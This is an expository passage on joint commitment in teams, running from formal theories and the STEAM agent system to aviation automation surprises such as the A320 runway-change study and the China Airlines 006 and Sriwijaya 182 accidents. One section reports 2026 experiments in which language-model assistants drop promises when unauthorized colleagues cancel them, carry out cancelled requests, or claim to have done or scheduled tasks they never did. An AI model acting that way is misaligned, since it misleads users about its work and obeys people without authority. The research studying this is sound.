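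Agreeing face to face is not enough if the agreement covers too little. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, considered two drivers who each intend to do their part as long as the other does, and who both know this. Alice might realize that she doesn't know where Bob lives and so can't lead him there. She would then drop the goal, and nothing in the agreement would stop her from speeding away. Or Bob might realize that he knows the way and pull over to enjoy the scenery.

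The convoy can also break up even when neither driver has quit. If Bob stops because his engine is failing, Alice may think he has found his way. Bob may foresee this and keep driving anyway. As long as either of them could quit without telling the other, each has to wonder what the other's moves mean.

### The joint persistent goal

Levesque and colleagues wanted a definition of commitment from which the missing signals would follow. They began with the commitment of one person. Someone has a persistent goal *p* if they believe *p* is not yet true, want it to become true, and keep wanting it until they believe that it is true, that it never will be, or that the reason for wanting it is gone.

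The obvious way to extend the definition to two people is to replace each belief with a mutual belief, as though the pair had one mind. This works only if neither person ever makes a private discovery. If Alice discovers on her own that she cannot lead Bob home, she has to drop the goal, but the definition requires both of them to keep it until they mutually believe it is impossible.

The final definition allows for private discoveries. Let *p* be that Alice has led Bob to where he knows his way, and *q* the reason they want this. MB stands for what the two mutually believe, BEL for what one of them believes and GOAL for what one of them wants. The sign ◇ means "at some time", □ means "from now on", and ¬ means "not". Alice and Bob have a joint persistent goal if three conditions hold:

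1. MB(¬*p*). They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. MB(GOAL-Alice ◇*p* and GOAL-Bob ◇*p*). They mutually believe that each wants *p* to come true.
3. UNTIL [MB(*p*) or MB(□¬*p*) or MB(¬*q*)], MB(WG-Alice *p* and WG-Bob *p*). Until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that it never will be, or that the reason for it has gone, they mutually believe that each holds *p* as a weak goal.

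Alice holds *p* as a weak goal (WG) if she is in one of these situations:

- ¬BEL(*p*) and GOAL(◇*p*): she does not believe *p* is true, and wants it to be;
- BEL(*p*) and GOAL(◇MB(*p*)): she believes *p* is true, and wants both of them to know it;
- BEL(□¬*p*) and GOAL(◇MB(□¬*p*)): she believes *p* will never be true, and wants both of them to know it.

The duty to tell follows by elimination. When Alice discovers that she does not know where Bob lives, she stops wanting *p*, which rules out the first situation. She does not believe that *p* has come true, which rules out the second. But she and Bob do not yet mutually believe that *p* is impossible, so the third condition still requires her to have a weak goal. That leaves the last situation, in which she wants both of them to know that the convoy has failed. She must keep wanting this until they do, which normally means that she has to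 tell Bob. The same reasoning applies to Bob when he recognizes the way home.

The 1990 definition of a weak goal doesn't cover a goal that has become pointless, although the third condition mentions that case. Later versions add it, so if Bob decides to stay with a friend in town, he has to tell Alice that too.

This explains why Bob can sensibly keep following when he begins to suspect that Alice is lost. If she is, she is committed to telling him, so he will not waste his time for long. If he left on suspicion alone, and she knew that he would, the convoy would break up at the first odd turn. Levesque and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each make the safer choice both end up worse off. They also use the theory to explain why contracts normally require something concrete to be delivered, since a party to a contract has to show that the work is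 done as well as do it.

The definition is stricter than the Basic Compact about when a partner may leave. Alice can drop out under the compact because she is tired, provided she says so, but under a joint persistent goal she cannot unless *q* allows for it. The definition is also more fragile, because a suspicion on either side means there was never a joint commitment, while the compact survives an angry argument. It also requires partners to share much less. They must report what has become of the goal, but Gary could have done so fully and still not told Dave about the handouts.

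### Other accounts of acting together

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains cooperation in terms of what each individual intends. In what he calls shared cooperative activity, as Blomberg describes it, the participants' intentions interlock. Alice intends that she and Bob drive home together, partly through Bob's intending the same, and each tries to make their plans fit the other's. If Alice means to take the highway and Bob refuses to drive on it, they need to agree on a route. The account doesn't separately require them to report failure, though a driver who wanted the other's part to succeed would normally do so.

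SharedPlans, a theory by the computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus, also does not assume a joint state of mind. It relies on an attitude they call "intending that", which one person can take towards what another does. In a full SharedPlan, the members mutually believe that they all intend the group to do the job, and they agree on a recipe for it. For each step, some person or subgroup has a plan, and the others intend that this person or subgroup succeed. Members need not know the details of each other's steps. Groups usually have only a partial SharedPlan and keep talking to fill in the gaps.

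SharedPlans comes closer to explaining what went wrong with the handouts. If Gary intends that Dave run the session, and believes that Dave cannot do so without the exercise, Gary has a reason to mention the exercise even though the goal is neither achieved nor lost. But he has to work out what Dave needs. The joint persistent goal gives a rule that covers fewer cases but is simpler, which made it attractive to people writing software.

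### When a message is worth sending

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes STEAM, a program that gave software agents a general model of teamwork. The agents flew simulated helicopters in military training exercises. An earlier version of the agents used coordination rules written for each situation and kept failing in ways nobody had foreseen. In one exercise, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

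In STEAM, a leader started an activity by broadcasting a request, which every member had to confirm. Alice and Bob had no such direct agreement when they relied on their friend. An agent that found the activity finished, impossible or irrelevant had to tell the team before it could stop, so the commander could no longer leave without the others knowing.

A rule that agents must tell each other what they know doesn't help with the crashed scout, which can't send a message. To handle such cases, STEAM recorded which roles an activity depended on. If the others learned that the scout was gone and nobody could replace it, they concluded that the mission had failed and flew home. An agent that monitors its partners this way is less likely to assume that silence means all is well.

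Constant reporting costs time, and on a battlefield it may give away a position. *Joint intentions theory*, the general name for Cohen and Levesque's approach, leaves open how partners reach mutual belief, as *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) points out. One early system simply had agents announce success as soon as they believed in it. Tambe's agents instead weighed the cost of a message against the cost of leaving it out. They sent one if

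τ × *C*mt > *C*c

where τ is the probability that the others do not already know, *C*mt is the cost of the miscoordination that would follow, and *C*c is the cost of the message.

STEAM used only low, medium and high values, but invented numbers for the convoy show how the rule works. Suppose a phone call takes one minute of Alice and Bob's combined time, and losing each other would waste 20. Alice sees a sign that the road ahead is closed, so she has to abandon the route they agreed on. She should call if the chance that Bob missed the sign is above 5 percent. If he is right behind her with a clear view, she might put the chance at 2 percent. The expected loss from silence is then 0.4 minutes, less than the call would take, so she shouldn't call. If a truck is between them, the chance might be 30 percent, which makes the expected loss six minutes, so she should call.

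Now suppose she has not noticed the truck. She still puts the chance at 2 percent, so following the rule saves her one minute but loses an expected six. This is a small example of the fundamental common ground breakdown, because her arithmetic is correct but she is wrong about what Bob knows.

Tambe also covered cases where an agent is unsure whether the plan is finished. Let δ be the probability that it is, and *C*n the nuisance of a false alarm. An agent calls the plan off only if δ × τ × *C*mt > *C*c + (1 − δ) × *C*n. If Alice thinks the closure is only 50% likely, and a needless detour would waste 10 minutes, the truck case gives 3 on the left and 6 on the right, so she should not call off the route. In such cases, STEAM's agents could send a weaker message reporting a threat to the plan, for which *C*n was zero.

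Tambe compared these agents with a "cautious" team that always communicated and a "reckless" one that hardly did. The cautious helicopters sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages for the same mission, and with more than six of them the simulation could no longer run in real time. In one test the reckless team got stuck on its way to the battle position because a message wasn't sent. In another it succeeded with only one or two messages, but it failed when Tambe changed the scenario so that the transport helicopters arrived late.

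These are good results for a theory that began with two cars, and military pilots who watched the exercises judged the agents favourably. But STEAM had an easy way to estimate τ, which relied on the assumption that all team members had the same senses, so whatever one agent could see, its neighbours could see too. That is reasonable for copies of one program in a simulator, but the Army commander in front of the common operating picture could not assume it about a staff officer in the same command post.

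### The dispute over machines as teammates

Klein and colleagues knew of this work and granted that software agents had managed a limited form of the compact among themselves, but they had doubts about teams that include people. They described a basic asymmetry in which a person can appreciate nuance and make allowances for the machine, but the machine cannot do the same for the person. The person therefore has to supply whatever is missing. Their comparison with a young child was meant to show how much the person might have to supply.

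*Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* (Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the effort of working together with a five-year-old who helps with the dishes. The adult may not save any effort, because watching the child replaces washing the plates. The paper also reprints a list of what people and machines need from each other. Machines need people to keep them in touch with the context and to notice when the world has changed in a way their model does not cover. People build machines to help them keep track of events, but only people can tell when a machine's whole model is wrong.

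Language models have weakened some of the evidence for this asymmetry. They interpret requests far less literally than the software of 2004 did, and can ask a sensible question when a request is ambiguous. But the person still did most of the adapting in the matching games, and people working with AI partners have made fewer repairs than people working with each other.

William Clancey objects that a machine has no project of its own, and his objection would stand even if the machine did its share of the work. In his sense, a collaborator can bargain over the work or refuse it. Clancey may be right about the word "collaboration", but his objection doesn't help predict whether a machine will report that it has lost the way. A hired driver, for example, could lead the convoy well without caring at all about Bob's evening.

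Other critics worry about how the word "teammate" affects designers and users. According to *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* in *Strategic Finance*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks it encourages designers to imitate human abilities instead of using what computers do well. He prefers "tele-bots", a name that emphasizes the human controller. The same article quotes Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warns that people may become attached to humanlike robots, misjudge their purpose, and expect them to take responsibility.

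*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports an experiment with 56 people in which those who were told that they and a computer depended on each other came to treat the computer as a teammate. Shneiderman, in a book extract published as *Hitting the Books*, uses the term "Nass's fallacy" for concluding from such findings that designers should make robots social. People's willingness to respond to a humanlike machine does not show that a different design would work worse. But in 2007 Clifford Nass himself, with Victoria Groom, argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that people would find them untrustworthy and reject them from their teams. The 1996 and 2007 positions are compatible, since people may readily treat something as a teammate and later find that it does not behave like one.

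On a functional account, a machine is a teammate if it does a team member's job. A contributor to *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion among human factors specialists, defines a teammate as a member of an interdependent group who has a role and works towards a common goal. By this definition, machines can be teammates in the way that animals can, and the contributor suggests thinking of them as another species. A sheepdog, for example, has no contract with the shepherd and could not explain one, but the shepherd can direct it and predict what it will do.

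The disagreement is partly about how much a team has to share. Cohen and Levesque deny that ordinary traffic involves teamwork. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, agree, and say that a driverless car and the other road users are not a team because they have no overarching goal in common. Klein and colleagues do count highway driving as joint activity. A machine can meet their requirement for taking part long before it meets Clancey's.

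The functional account seems the most useful for judging particular machines, provided it counts all the duties. STEAM's agents reliably reported the end of a task, but that does not show that they could have explained an unfamiliar plan to a puzzled person, which the compact may also require. Even if a machine behaves as if it were committed, that does not settle whether anybody can hold it to account or whether people are entitled to rely on it.

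### Promises by language models

Two experiments from October 2026 test this behaviour directly. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) put an AI assistant in a team's chat channel. One member asks it to do something later, such as booking a room once the agenda is final, and it promises to. Then either that member or someone else sends a message to cancel the request.

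Wei and colleagues hold that an assistant can be released from a promise only by the person it is owed to, anyone that person names, or anyone the operator's policy authorizes, regardless of rank. An assistant can therefore fail by dropping a promise when someone without that authority cancels it, or by keeping a promise after a proper cancellation. Testing for both failures is a good precaution, because an assistant that ignored every cancellation would pass a test for the first alone.

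Without a policy on who could cancel, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83 percent of runs when a colleague of equal rank directly told it to. It never carried out a promise that the right person had cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, went ahead in 69 percent of runs after the requester had cancelled, often a few turns after acknowledging the cancellation.

In one condition, which reproduces the example of the friend at the party, a colleague reports that the requester no longer wants the room, and the right response is to ask the requester. Four of the six models asked in at most 10 percent of runs, and the other two in 32 and 44 percent. Adding a paragraph of policy raised these rates to between 49 and 100 percent. With the policy, GPT-6.1 Sol also almost entirely stopped obeying people who had no right to cancel.

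The policy did little for the smaller models that kept promises after they were cancelled, because these models had lost track of whether they still owed anything. Keeping a written ledger of commitments eliminated this error in four of the five models tested with one. With both the ledger and the policy, GPT-6 Luna handled 83 percent of cases fully correctly, up from 49 percent with the policy alone. In Levesque's terms, a commitment lasts until something ends it. The ledger helps models carry a commitment from one turn to the next and record whether it is still in force.

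A chatbot that offers to remind someone tomorrow may be unable to keep its promise because it has no way to run again until that person writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave models 293 requests of this kind, such as a reminder to pay the rent. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small, openly available models promised something impossible or claimed to have already done it in 45.9 percent of their responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 percent, but it also graded the responses, including its own.

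A person who makes a joint commitment and then finds it impossible still has to say so. A chatbot that stops running at the end of its turn cannot do that later, however well it understands the duty. Tang and colleagues therefore judge a promise by the whole system, including its scheduler, its memory and anything else that lets it act. When the models had no way to fulfil a request, giving them a few facts about their situation cut the smaller models' failures nearly in half. The facts made no difference when the models had a scheduler and needed to use it. Every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised a reminder without setting one.

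Both experiments use short scripted exchanges and simulated tools, so they provide little evidence of how often such failures happen in real use. They show that a model can state a commitment with nothing to support it, and that ordinary software can provide some of the missing support. A related problem is that agents on longer tasks do not always report trouble.

### Who answers for the promise, and who may rely on it

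The person whose room nobody booked needs someone to complain to. *Promise theory*, a formal account of cooperation among independent agents, starts from the idea that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) holds that a promise comes from the principal who made it, even when it depends on an assistant's help. The recipient may not know the assistant exists. On this view, if a company promises customers a reply and uses a language model to write it, the promise is the company's.

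*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses chains of conditional promises to trace which agent's behaviour caused a failure. That would help an investigator, and a ledger like the one in Wei and colleagues' experiment would provide some of the evidence. But finding the agent that dropped a request does not make it answerable, because it cannot compensate anyone and the people who build or run it have to correct it. If they can disown what it says, the user has no one to hold to its promises.

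People can rely on a machine that has no intentions. They rely on alarm clocks, for example, because they have good evidence that the alarm will ring. Similarly, someone who asks an AI agent for a reminder is entitled to count on it if the agent has set it in a working scheduler. But the message "I'll remind you at nine" reads the same whether or not the agent has done this. Displaying the scheduled reminder would give the user a better reason to rely on it than a warmer promise would.

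People's feelings about a machine do not closely match this evidence. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, argue that a sense of commitment makes people more willing to contribute to a shared goal and to rely on a partner's contribution. In *The perception of a robot partner's effort elicits a sense of commitment*, participants played a version of the video game Snake that grew more boring over time, and they could end each round whenever they liked. They believed their partner was a humanoid robot connected over the internet, and they kept playing longer when it seemed to be making an effort.

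*Feeling Committed to a Robot* suggests that people who feel committed to a robot may be more patient when it works badly, more willing to teach it, and more watchful when it works so smoothly that they get bored. Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019), in *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, treat commitment as something robots should also be able to manage, and draw on two philosophical approaches to work out what that would take. A robot that only looks as though it is trying could still keep a person committed to a task it has already abandoned, as Alice would keep Bob committed if she went on leading him after realizing she was lost.

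## A runway change that erased the altitude limits

A partner can continue a joint task but drop part of the agreement. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how pilots cope when a cockpit computer does this. In experiments published in 2000, experienced airline pilots flew realistic full missions, with air traffic control, in an Airbus A320 simulator. Klein and colleagues, who include Woods, retell one scenario to show that the fundamental common ground breakdown can also occur between a person and a machine.

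The computer was the flight management system, which stores the planned route and guides the aircraft along it. Pilots type in the route, the runway and any altitude limits. A limit might require the aircraft to cross a waypoint (a named position on the route) at or above 8,000 feet to stay clear of traffic below.

As the pilot prepared to descend, a controller cleared the aircraft to approach runway 24L and gave altitude limits for several waypoints on the way. The pilot entered the runway and the limits. An equipment failure soon led the controller to switch the aircraft to 24R, the parallel runway, and the pilot entered the change. The system accepted the new runway and began working towards it, but deleted all the altitude limits the pilot had entered. The limits still applied, because the controller had changed only the runway. The only sign of the deletion was that two indications,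 shown when limits are in the program, disappeared from the displays.

Of the 18 pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what the system had done. The other 14 noticed at some point, but 12 of them could not recover before the aircraft broke the altitude limits. The aircraft would break the limits unless the pilot stepped in, so only 2 of the 18 prevented it. The sample is small, but carelessness by a few individuals can't explain 16 failures among 18 pilots. The 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 65 to 99 percent.

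### Why the computer dropped the limits

The deletion was deliberate. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why the Boeing 757 and many other Boeing aircraft have the same feature. A change of runway often means landing from the opposite direction, so the aircraft will descend along a different path and the old limits may no longer make sense. The designers therefore assumed that the pilot would want to plan a new descent. That assumption fails when the aircraft only sidesteps to a parallel runway, but the computer has no information about why the runway changed and no way to get it.

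Runways are numbered by compass direction, so 24L and 24R point the same way, while an aircraft landing from the other end would use a runway numbered 06. Software could have compared the numbers to tell a change to a parallel runway from a change of landing direction. It would still have needed to check with the pilot, because parallel runways can have different approach procedures.

A human colleague would have kept the limits without being asked, because both pilots in a cockpit know what the limits are for and that moving to the neighbouring runway does not change the limits. A colleague who was unsure could ask "Same altitudes?" and get an answer in a second or two.

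The breakdown follows the same four steps as the one over Gary's handouts:

1. The pilot believed that the system still had the altitude limits, having entered them shortly before.
2. The system no longer had them, and nothing in its program registered that it should.
3. It therefore displayed no question or warning.
4. The pilot took the accepted runway and the lack of a warning as confirmation that the rest of the plan still stood.

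The pilot had better grounds for this belief than Gary had for his. Gary never made sure that Dave had the exercise, whereas the pilot had given the system the limits and it had stored them. The pilot's belief was true until the pilot entered the next instruction.

The case also shows a weakness in the joint action ladder when one partner is a machine. When a person acts on a message, that is usually good evidence that they understood it. The flight management system acted on the runway change promptly and correctly, but that was no evidence that it understood what the pilot wanted to keep unchanged.

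### Why pilots miss a missing indication

A pilot would notice the two missing indications only by remembering that they should be there and thinking to look. Olson reports that pilots in highly automated cockpits have moved away from scanning all their instruments. They check particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, so a pilot who does not expect a deletion has no reason to check for one.

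Even a pilot who wants to check may have trouble. A flight management computer holds far more information than it can show at once, so the pilot has to remember which page to open. In a simulator study that Olson describes, nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened a page with the needed information still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) distinguish between available data and an observable system. Data are available if they appear somewhere in some form. Observability depends on how much mental work it takes to interpret them, and is tested by whether a display helps people notice things they were not looking for. By this test, the A320's displays made the deletion available but hardly observable.

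Woods and Sarter also found that crews usually discover such misunderstandings when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through an altitude where it should have levelled off, and rarely from the displays. By then there may be little time to recover. This probably explains why noticing the problem helped so few of the 14 pilots, who would have had to diagnose and correct it during the descent. The psychologist Earl Wiener called automation "clumsy" when it saves work in quiet periods and adds to it in busy ones, and arrivals are among the busiest.

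A message about the deletion would have given pilots only one more line of text to read. If 4 pilots in 18 would never find out for themselves, the chance that a pilot does not know is at least 22 percent. Tambe's rule for his software agents would then justify the message if breaking an altitude limit is more than four and a half times as bad as reading that line, which it surely is.

### Automation surprises

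Wiener had already reported in 1989 that the most advanced flight automation often left pilots wondering what it was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. Klein and colleagues take these questions as evidence that pilots and automation lacked interpredictability. Woods and Sarter later heard other questions, including "How did I get into this mode?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?"

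They call such incidents automation surprises, meaning that the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they did. They found the risk greatest when three conditions coincide: the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilots' understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The runway scenario meets all three if deleting the limits counts as the system's own action, since the pilot had just instructed it to change the runway but not to delete the limits.

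Many surprises involve mode confusion, in which a pilot loses track of which mode the automation is in. The same input can have very different effects in different modes. In January 1992, the crew of an A320 approaching Strasbourg meant to set a descent angle of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated their input as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway.

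Sarter and Woods had been documenting these problems since the early 1990s. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), they brought together pilots' experiences with the flight management system and an experiment on how well pilots understood it. According to Olson, most of the pilots surveyed in this line of research said the automation had surprised them. Sarter and Woods then collected accounts of surprises from A320 pilots to find out whether a more advanced aircraft caused the same trouble. As automation took over direct control, pilots made fewer wrong control inputs but more often failed to step in when they needed to, which is the failure the runway scenario tested for.

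The researchers designed the simulator scenario to create this problem, so the failure rate doesn't estimate how often it happens on airline flights. Woods and Sarter say that such breakdowns are common in demanding simulations and occasional on real flights, mostly without serious consequences. They have been a major factor in a few accidents.

One of those accidents also began with a change of approach. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 bound for Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected offer to land straight ahead to the south, which left them short of time. They meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo but entered "R", which the computer matched to a beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles away. The aircraft turned almost all the way round while descending among mountains, and the crew took nearly a minute to notice. The change of waypoints had also removed navigation information from the displays,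 as Olson notes, so the crew were unsure of their position and did not know how close they were to the rising ground that the aircraft then hit.

### Better training or a better machine?

Some in the industry thought the remedy was to train pilots better. Woods and Sarter quote a 1997 presentation on Airbus's approach to human factors that described "clear misuse of automation" in crashes of "trouble free aircraft". An article from the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes the ATA, the trade association of U.S. airlines, calling for airlines "or their pilots" to act soon to prevent common mode errors.

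According to Flight Safety Foundation guidance, pilots need to understand the automation well enough to answer three questions at any time: what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing that, and what they planned for it to do next. These largely overlap with Wiener's questions but make the pilot responsible for knowing the answers. In the runway scenario, a pilot could know what they told the aircraft to do and still be wrong about whether it was doing it.

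The case for training is stronger here than it may seem, because the deletion follows a fixed rule. A pilot who knew the rule could make a habit of re-entering the limits after every runway change, without needing to notice that they were missing.

The main reply is that there are too many such rules to teach. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that the systems took more time to learn than courses allowed, so they taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service. When teaching improved, airlines tended to shorten the course instead of aiming for a higher standard. Pilots may also know a rule in the classroom but fail to recall it in flight, especially if they rarely need it.

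Experience does not reliably fill the gap either. In a 1999 simulator study of a different automated system, Olson found that pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their aircraft type were the least likely to detect that the system was misbehaving. He suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it. A second pilot who checks each entry catches relatively few errors, because both pilots tend to understand the situation in the same way.

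Woods and Sarter still want airlines to spend more on training, and they think blaming designers instead of pilots would achieve nothing. They object to the assumption that either the person or the machine must have failed, when the failure lies in how the two coordinate.

The experiment showed that these pilots' training was not enough with the displays they were using. It did not compare pilots with different training or different displays, so it cannot show how much each remedy would help. Training could prevent this error now that researchers have identified it, but every other hidden rule would need its own lesson. A clear message is the better first step because it would help even pilots who had never heard of the rule.

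Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that designers should build in observability and directability from the start. Observability lets people see what the automation is doing and will do next, and directability lets them easily redirect it. Pilots come to ignore a system that interrupts them too often, so more alerts are not always better. Woods and Sarter recommend displays that draw attention to changes, show what should happen next, and let pilots spot anything abnormal at a glance. The moving map already did this for the horizontal route, but they thought a good equivalent for the descent would be much harder to design.

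### Does the problem persist?

Some newer airliners, including the Boeing 787 and the Airbus A350, have a display that shows the planned descent from the side, but mode confusion has continued. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, a short news item, describes a survey by the researcher Joris Field of 145 airline pilots, who reported an average of two mode confusion events a year. The largest source was vertical navigation, the function that handles altitude limits. The survey relies on pilots' own reports and can't show whether the problem has become rarer since the 1990s.

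In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three people died. The pilot expected the autothrottle to maintain speed, but his earlier actions had put it in a mode that did not. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident mainly to the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. It also found that the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not adequately explained, contributed to the accident. These findings support both sides of the argument over training and design.

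Current equipment can still discard a pilot's entries when the runway changes. Garmin's *Updating the Arrival Runway* (2026), part of a manual for the company's cockpit systems, describes a button that simplifies the change. When the pilot presses it and chooses another runway, the system loads the new arrival procedure and removes any changes or additions the pilot has made to the old procedure's waypoints. The manual's example is a holding pattern, but the wording seems to also cover an altitude limit that a controller gave by radio and the pilot typed in. Limits published as part of the new procedure would presumably load with it.

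The manual does at least include a warning about this. According to Garmin's *Deleting An Altitude Constraint*, a confirmation window appears on the same equipment when a pilot deletes a single limit by hand. The instructions for changing the runway mention no such window, although a pilot changing the runway is much less likely to be thinking about the limits.

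## Autopilots that compensate without saying so

An autopilot can mislead pilots even when it does exactly what they asked, unlike the flight management system, which misled them by discarding part of what they had told it. If the autopilot's task is to keep the wings level and something starts to pull one wing down, it moves the controls to counter the pull. As the pull grows, the autopilot gets closer to the limit of what it can do, but the aircraft flies as before. Pilots who watch only the result can't tell how much the autopilot is correcting.

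### Flight 006

On February 19, 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 carrying 274 people, was nearly ten hours into its flight from Taipei to Los Angeles. It was cruising at 41,000 feet, above the clouds. One automatic system controlled its altitude and thrust, and an autopilot kept it on course. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened next from the flight recorder and interviews with the crew.

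According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the automatic throttles moved forward shortly after 10:11 Pacific time to regain speed lost in turbulence. Three engines responded, but the fourth, the outermost on the right wing, stayed at low power and went out about a minute and a half later. The uneven thrust pushed the aircraft to the right. Pilots normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move it and could only turn the control wheel to the left, which works panels on the wings. This kept the aircraft straight at first but made it fly slightly sideways, which added drag and slowed it further. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot had to turn the wheel more.

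| Time | Altitude (feet) | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 40,900 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 40,900 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 40,900 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 40,900 | At the limit | Level, rolling right |
| 10:14:33 | Just starting to fall | At the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 40,442 | Captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |
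| 10:15:23 | 30,132 | Under manual control | 25° right, after a complete roll |
| 10:17:13 | 9,577 | Under manual control | Fairly stable |

During these minutes the captain was thinking about the engine and then about the falling speed. He had the flight engineer try to restart the engine at 41,000 feet, although it could not be expected to start above 30,000. The first officer radioed for permission to descend. At about 10:14:30 the captain released the altitude hold and used the autopilot to lower the nose. The speed kept falling, so he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster by hand.

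The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into the clouds with its nose as much as 69° below the horizon. The captain regained control only after it came out of the clouds at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. The aircraft had fallen about 31,000 feet in under two and a half minutes and lost large pieces of its tail. Everyone survived, two with serious injuries.

As the dive began, both pilots thought their attitude indicators, which show the aircraft's tilt relative to the horizon, had failed. The captain checked his own, the first officer's and a standby. All three agreed, but the reading seemed impossible to him. The NTSB found no sign of a failure. The coordination surprise was so large that the pilots' first response was to doubt their instruments rather than their own understanding of the flight.

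The aircraft was already banked 64° when the autopilot was disconnected, so the disconnection did not cause the roll. The autopilot had masked the trouble only until about 10:13:58. Until then, the attitude indicator showed the wings level or tilted slightly left, and the heading had drifted by only about 4°. The clearest sign was the position of the control wheel, which the captain was not holding and did not include in his regular instrument scan. For the 52 seconds after 10:13:58, the roll was plain on the attitude indicator, right beside the airspeed indicator he was watching. The first officer looked up from his radio call and noticed what he remembered as a slight bank.

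The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The procedure in his training manual was to correct with the rudder after an engine failure and then disengage the autopilot. It was after two in the morning in Taipei, but the NTSB did not think the evidence showed that fatigue had impaired him. The board issued no recommendations, including on autopilot design.

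### A layer of ice and a stuck lever

On January 9, 1997, Comair Flight 3272, a twin-propeller Embraer, was in a left turn at 4,000 feet near Monroe, Michigan, with its autopilot on. Ice on the wings and a low airspeed with the flaps retracted had reduced lift and increased drag, according to *Embraer EMB-120RT*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. The autopilot was holding the wheel to the right to stop the turn from steepening. When it disconnected automatically, the aircraft rolled almost upside down and hit the ground, killing all 29 people on board.

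The pilots could see their airspeed and the position of the wheel, but a thin layer of ice may have been hard to notice. The NTSB concluded in *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force needed to hold the turn, and could have sped up in time. It mainly blamed inadequate certification standards and operating procedures for flight in ice, and listed the crew's acceptance of a low speed as a contributing factor, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Thin, Rough Ice Accumulation Causes Twin-turboprop Aircraft Upset* (1999). The NTSB (1998) also faulted the FAA for not requiring adequate minimum speeds in icing conditions.

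Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, a Boeing 737 with 62 people on board, took off from Jakarta on January 9, 2021. *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021* summarizes the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency. The autopilot was steering, and the autothrottle was moving the levers that control the two engines. At about 8,000 feet the aircraft needed less thrust, but the right lever did not move because of friction or binding in its mechanism. The autothrottle compensated by pulling the left lever further and further back.

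The autopilot was meanwhile holding the wheel to the right to turn the aircraft right, against a growing push to the left. At about 10,450 feet, the wings came level and the aircraft began to turn left. At about 10,700 feet, it was banked 37° to the left and an automatic voice called "bank angle". The captain touched a switch that disconnected the autopilot, then turned the wheel to the left for about four seconds, which steepened the bank. The aircraft hit the sea 23 seconds after it began to descend, and everyone on board died.

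KNKT suggested that the captain may have thought the aircraft was rolling too far to the right. He had ordered a right turn, and the wheel was turned to the right. If he did think this, the position in which the autopilot held the wheel misled him, because it looks the same whether the aircraft is turning right or failing to. The attitude indicator would have shown the difference. The Jakarta Post's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022) quotes KNKT as saying that the pilots could also have checked the engine readings and the position of the levers. KNKT thought complacency about the automation, and a tendency to see what they expected, might explain why they did not.

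The aircraft had a safeguard against this fault, a monitor that uses the position of the spoilers, panels on top of the wings, to detect uneven thrust and switch off the autothrottle (FlightGlobal, 2022). KNKT calculated that the monitor should have acted 30 seconds before the autothrottle disconnected, and concluded that a false reading of the spoilers' position had probably delayed it. *SJ182 A Sequence to Tragedy* (satcom.guru, 2022), by the former Boeing engineer Peter Lemme, attributes the false reading to a badly adjusted sensor, although KNKT could not determine its cause.

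Recorded data showed that the fault had left the thrust levers uneven on seven earlier flights. On five of them, the right lever freed itself before either pilot noticed, and no crew reported any of the seven. Pilots had reported other autothrottle trouble 65 times since 2012 or 2013, and engineers often responded by cleaning electrical connectors. They stopped looking when the system passed its built-in test. Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Boeing 737-524 (WL) PK-CLC, Saturday 9 January 2021* lists this maintenance among the contributing factors, along with the lack of a national standard for training pilots to recover from such upsets.

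### Is there too much automation or too little feedback?

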